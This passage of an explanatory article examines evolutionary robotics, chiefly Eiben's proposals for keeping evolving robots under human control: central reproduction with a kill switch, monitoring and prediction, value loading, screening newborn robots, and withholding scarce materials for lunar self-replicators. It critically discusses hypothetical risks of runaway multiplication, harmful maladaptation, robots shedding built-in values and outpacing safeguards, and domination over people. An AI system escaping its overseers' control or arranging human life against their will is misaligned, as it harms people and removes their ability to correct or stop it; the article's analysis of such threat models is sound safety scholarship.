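One of the winners, with two working appendages, rotated unfamiliar objects at an average of 1.39 radians per second, almost twice the speed of the best earlier design. The same robot had reached 3.66 in simulation. Another picked up unfamiliar objects in about eight of ten attempts. These robots are far more capable than ARE's, but their real-world performance did not influence their evolution. Guo and colleagues consider evolution without simulation "prohibitively expensive for all but the simplest robots".

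A team at MIT did feed real results back into design, but with AI agents instead of evolution. In *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), four AI coding agents designed robots to cross obstacles such as walls, gaps and ropes. The team built 135 of the designs by hand, which took an estimated 240 hours including repairs and testing. At first, none of 15 designs that had passed in simulation could cross the real course. One agent then used measurements and videos of the failures to correct the simulator. After that, 73% of the designs that passed in simulation at the two easier levels also worked in reality. The figure rose to 93% once the agents had redesigned their failed robots.

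Nehme and colleagues also gave a genetic algorithm, a standard form of evolutionary search, the same 30 simulations per task as the agents, and it solved none of the tasks. Thirty simulations are very few for evolution. ARE's algorithm needed about 15,000 tests to solve its beacon task. The obstacles also favour the agents, which can draw on what engineers already know about climbing walls and crossing gaps. Eiben's rainforest robot is meant for places where engineers lack such knowledge. But he accepts that real-world evolution has to make progress with few robots, and the best agent typically needed fewer than ten simulations to find a design that passed.

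## How did Eiben propose to keep robot evolution under human control?

Eiben's main proposal is that robots should never be able to make other robots by themselves. One central facility should build them all, so that people can stop the process by switching the facility off. He worries about what will happen if robot evolution starts to work well. ARE's 20 evolved robots posed no threat, because they could not reproduce without a fabricator, and the fabricator needed a person to watch it.

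Six years before ARE began, *Embodied artificial evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012) warned of "runaway evolution", in which a population grows out of control and perhaps develops new, unwanted features. Sealed laboratories like those used for dangerous germs would reduce the risk but rule out many of the uses Eiben had in mind, such as medical robots inside the body. Robots in the open would need a "kill switch" to shut the system down. Eiben and his colleagues also called for a milder "freeze switch", which would stop further evolution once the robots were good enough but leave the system running.

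Eiben addressed human control of robot evolution most fully in *Robot Evolution: Ethical Concerns* (2021), which he wrote with the ecologist Jacintha Ellers and the ethicists Gerben Meynen and Sven Nyholm. The paper uses ARE's fabricator as an example, but it is not a statement by the consortium, and none of the other four ARE investigators is an author.

### Why evolution weakens control

In second-order engineering, people design the system that designs the robots, so they have less influence over the robots themselves. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues see two further problems with evolution. Evolution produces many variants, most of which fail, and each arbitrary new body could behave harmfully. Major evolutionary changes also tend to arise when existing features combine to serve a new function, and nobody can reliably predict what that function will be or how much difference it will make.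 A safety assessment therefore has to cover what the population might become as well as the robots that exist now.

Warnings about AI often concern superintelligence, which many people find implausible or at least remote. Eiben and his co-authors argue that evolving robots could do significant harm with only the intelligence of an animal, because they have bodies. Even robots with little individual intelligence might be dangerous in large numbers if they cooperated, as ants and wasps do.

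This makes harm easier to imagine but does not show that it is likely. Ants and wasps find their own food and breed without help, which ARE's robots could not do.

The paper names three risks:

| Risk | How it arises | The paper's example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Robots reproduce quickly and use up space, energy or raw materials | A plague of locusts, each harmless alone, that strips the crops from a vast area |
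| Maladaptation | Selection rewards success at the task and ignores side effects | Robots that take houses apart for the stones or cut up car tyres for the rubber |
| Domination | Robots become superior to people intellectually, physically or in emotional stability, and begin to arrange human life | A parent who understands a situation better than a child and limits where the child may go |

Maladaptation has the most support from experience. Evolution often finds solutions nobody asked for, and ARE produced harmless cases, such as the robot that drove straight only because its castors caught in the gaps between floor tiles. Domination is much more speculative. Domination through superior intellect would take far more than an animal's intelligence, so the argument from ants and wasps does not make it more plausible.

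### Central reproduction, prediction and values

People can't steer evolution directly, as a driver steers a car, so Eiben and his co-authors look for what ethicists call meaningful human control. This control can be indirect, as long as the system still responds to human interests and people can be held responsible for what it does. Eiben's team suggests three ways to achieve it.

Eiben's most concrete proposal is to allow reproduction only in a central facility. Its staff could count the robots, limit how many it makes per day, test each one before release and stop production altogether. In his interview with Rijcken, Eiben rejects any design in which robots lay eggs, become pregnant or divide like cells, because nobody could then stop them from reproducing. He also admits that shutting down production would not disable robots that already exist. The proposal therefore protects better against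 uncontrolled multiplication than against robots that evolve harmful traits, which could keep operating after they leave the facility.

Central reproduction seems to conflict with Eiben's own conditions for the evolution of things, which require robots to reproduce without central control. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019), Ellery and Eiben describe a compromise in which robots may combine their genomes freely, but only the central facility can turn a genome into a body. In the slides for his 2022 keynote, *Evoling Embodied Intelligence*, Eiben writes that central reproduction "does not invalidate the concept of evolution".

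The second proposal is to predict where evolution is heading, so that people can intervene in time. Robots are easier to monitor than animals because a computer can log their sensor readings, actions, messages and internal processes. But the 2021 paper concedes that nobody can yet predict how robots will evolve in the real world, and that there may be fundamental limits to such predictions. It argues that predictions can still be useful without being exact, as forecasts of weather and epidemics are. ARE's results suggest that even this will be difficult. Six robots with similar scores in simulation behaved quite differently in the real arena, and predicting how an existing robot will perform should be much easier than predicting what its distant descendants will be like.

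The third proposal, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls value loading, is to build robots that do not adopt goals dangerous to people. For example, they might have no wish to reproduce outside the central facility. But evolved robots can lose features their ancestors had, including values.

Discussing a 2018 paper he wrote with Dieter Vanderelst, Alan Winfield raises a different worry about building ethics into robots, which is that unscrupulous people could compromise those ethics. He considers the risk great enough to raise serious doubts about ethical decision-making in safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. He was not writing about evolved robots, but they would be open to the same tampering.

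Eiben and his co-authors expect evolution to work against any fixed safeguard, because the robots keep changing while the safeguard does not. They suggest several remedies:

- Every robot should carry a data recorder, like the flight recorder in an aircraft.
- The facility should screen each newborn before release and check that it still has the intended values. This would need new technology that keeps some features fixed while the rest evolve.
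- People should keep revising the controls to stay ahead of the robots.

The last remedy requires people to control the evolution indefinitely, which would be hardest in the remote places where Eiben most wants to use evolving robots.

### Who is responsible for an evolved robot?

Suppose an evolved robot injures someone. Engineers wrote its genetic language and the rules for mutation and recombination, but the dangerous feature may have arisen by chance many generations later. The 2021 paper calls this a responsibility gap, in which there is a serious risk of harm and someone ought to take responsibility for it, but it is not obvious who. The gap matters even before an injury, because people may fail to take precautions if nobody is already responsible.

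To fill the gap, the authors turn to a test of meaningful human control by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. The "track and trace" test has two parts:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour must stay in line with human values and interests.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace that behaviour to at least one person who understands how the process works and why it matters morally.

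Eiben and his co-authors add that people should be able to monitor the process as it happens, much as they track a parcel.

Eiben and his colleagues think their measures would largely meet the tracking requirement. A central facility would show how many robots are being made and of what types, predictions would show where evolution is heading, and people could stop the process if it went against human interests. They say the tracing requirement is still unmet, because nobody understands or controls the evolutionary process well enough. Research on evolving robots might eventually provide that understanding.

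Their view of tracking seems too generous, because it relies partly on predictions that, according to the same paper, nobody can yet make. Monitoring may also reveal that robots are acting against human interests, but only after the tracking requirement has failed.

A computer can store every genome and family tree, and staff can inspect a new genome before anyone builds the robot, then delete it if it fails a safety test. The records would show which ancestor a dangerous feature came from, but not whether anyone could have foreseen it. The authors are unsure how far the system's designers can be held responsible for its effects several generations later.

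### Could evolved robots deserve protection?

Eiben and his co-authors also ask whether people might owe something to the robots. They give two reasons why people might regard an evolving population as artificial life. The robots reproduce, which the paper describes as the crucial difference between life and non-life in biology, and they are products of evolution as well as human design. People who see the robots this way might feel obligations towards them, as many do towards whales, dolphins, dogs and cats.

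Human control could weaken if evolved robots count as living beings. Shutting them down might then seem more like killing than like switching off a machine, and people might hesitate to do it.

The argument is mostly about what people might come to feel, and it gives little reason to think that anyone could wrong a robot. Bacteria also reproduce and evolve, but few people object to killing them. The usual argument for protecting whales and dogs is that they can suffer, and the paper does not discuss whether evolved robots could. The objection is also weaker against the switch Eiben described to Rijcken, which prevents new robots but does not destroy existing ones.

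### Withholding materials on the Moon

A central facility does not suit every project. Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, has been developing a machine that would copy itself on the Moon from local materials and build infrastructure there cheaply. In Ellery and Eiben's example, each machine makes two copies per generation, and 13 generations produce about two million machines. This rapid growth is the main attraction of self-replication, and they judge central production impractical here because it would remove most of that growth.

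They propose to control the supply of scarce materials instead:

- **Salt from Earth.** The machines need sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon. Without them they could not make silicone plastics or some of the magnets for their motors.
- **Metals from asteroid deposits on the Moon.** A central operation near the lunar south pole would supply tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium. Without these, the machines could not make tool steel, other magnets or key electronic parts.

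People could therefore stop replication from either Earth or the Moon. The details depend on the location, and Ellery and Eiben note that withholding salt would not work on Mars.

Their other safeguards are meant to stop the machines from changing at all. Each machine would carry several copies of its genetic code, perhaps five, and error-correcting codes would repair copying mistakes. A built-in counter could limit the number of generations. The machines could not send messages to one another, and their neural networks would be fixed so that they could not learn, although the networks may need some adjustment to compensate for small differences in manufacture.

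Eiben could not use most of these safeguards in an EvoSphere, where robots have to vary and learn. He could still control the supply of an essential ingredient, which the 2021 paper recommends as an extra constraint on reproduction.

Ellery and Eiben end by doubting that people can fully control learning and evolution, on the Moon or elsewhere. They write that "partial control is no control" and consider it even more dangerous than having none, because it creates an illusion of control. Yet the 2021 paper offers only partial control, through indirect oversight, approximate predictions and safeguards that need constant revision. It cites the earlier paper but does not answer this objection. One possible answer is that some partial controls are still worth having. For example, a switch that reliably stops production is useful even if nobody can predict what the existing robots will do.

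### Did ARE follow these proposals?

Reproduction in ARE was already centralized. The robots could not build anything themselves, so switching off RoboFab would have ended reproduction. In *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution* (2023), Nitschke and Eiben argue that nobody should set up a physically evolving robot system without an emergency switch, and they call the EvoSphere design "naturally suited" to one.

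The project also checked its designs before building them, but for viability rather than safety. The software repaired or rejected robots that RoboFab could not print or assemble. According to Digital Trends' *Evolving, self-replicating robots are here* (2021), it also removed obviously flawed designs, such as a robot that appeared inside out. The project could have tested for safety at the same point, though there was little to test in robots this simple. ARE did not try value loading either.

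ARE's long-term vision is harder to reconcile with the ethics paper. According to the University of York's project page, young robots will learn in a "safe and controlled environment", but the long-term aim is for robots to work without direct human oversight. Emma Hart goes further in an article for The Conversation, writing that designing a useful robot for exploring other planets will mean removing "the human from the loop", with robots manufactured, assembled and tested autonomously. She describes the benefits and the engineering but not the risks.

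In his 2022 keynote, Eiben predicted that within five years there would be robot breeding farms that rely heavily on people. In five to fifteen years, he expected reproduction and selection to happen without people, and after that he expected robot colonies to do work such as mining. The ethics paper also predicts that robots will develop "on the job" without direct oversight.

In principle, a facility could run by itself while people kept the power to stop it, but someone would have to notice a problem and be able to reach the switch. Eiben told Rijcken that evolution on another planet would be neither directed nor controlled. His safeguards would therefore work best where people are already supervising the robots.

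### What other researchers have said about the risk

Winfield supports central reproduction for the same reason as Eiben. He told Digital Trends that the team preferred central hardware because "it's easy to kill the process". He wanted to avoid accidentally creating von Neumann replicators, machines that make copies of themselves that can also reproduce. He also saw a natural limit on reproduction in space, where a colony would have a finite supply of motors, sensors and electronics. These parts would gradually fail, and so would the RoboFabs.

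That limit holds only while robots cannot make such parts from local materials. Nitschke and Eiben expect motors, processors and sensors to become printable in the coming decade, and they welcome this because it would remove the main obstacle to robot reproduction. It would also weaken Winfield's safeguard, so human control would depend more on the stop switch and control over raw materials.

There may be plenty of time to prepare. Matt Hale, who built RoboFab, told Digital Trends that a fully autonomous system for evolving robots to do a real-world task was several decades away. The ethics paper predicts that the first robots to reproduce and evolve at least semi-autonomously will appear within a decade, but that is a less demanding milestone. Fumiya Iida, whose Cambridge team built the cube robots, wrote in *How we built a robot that can evolve* (2015) that he did not think the work was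 too dangerous. His robots' "children" were too simple to become mothers themselves, although he saw no reason why that could not change.

The closest published debate about controls like Eiben's concerns AI systems in general. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Eiben draws a similar contrast between breeding farms and open-ended evolution. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also want central human control of reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

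The philosopher Maarten Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because testers have to judge complex systems by their behaviour and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

The same problem would affect Eiben's screening of newborn robots. In ARE's hardware experiment, a robot's final controller had run only 11 times. A dangerous fault that appeared once in every hundred runs would go undetected in 11 runs about nine times out of ten. A safety test would need many more runs, in more varied conditions, and would slow a process already short of robots and time.

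In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators need a measurable way to decide when a system is evolvable enough to require special controls. Eiben's ethics paper does not set such a threshold or specify how many robots a facility may build, how long its staff should test each newborn, or what they would have to observe before using the switch.
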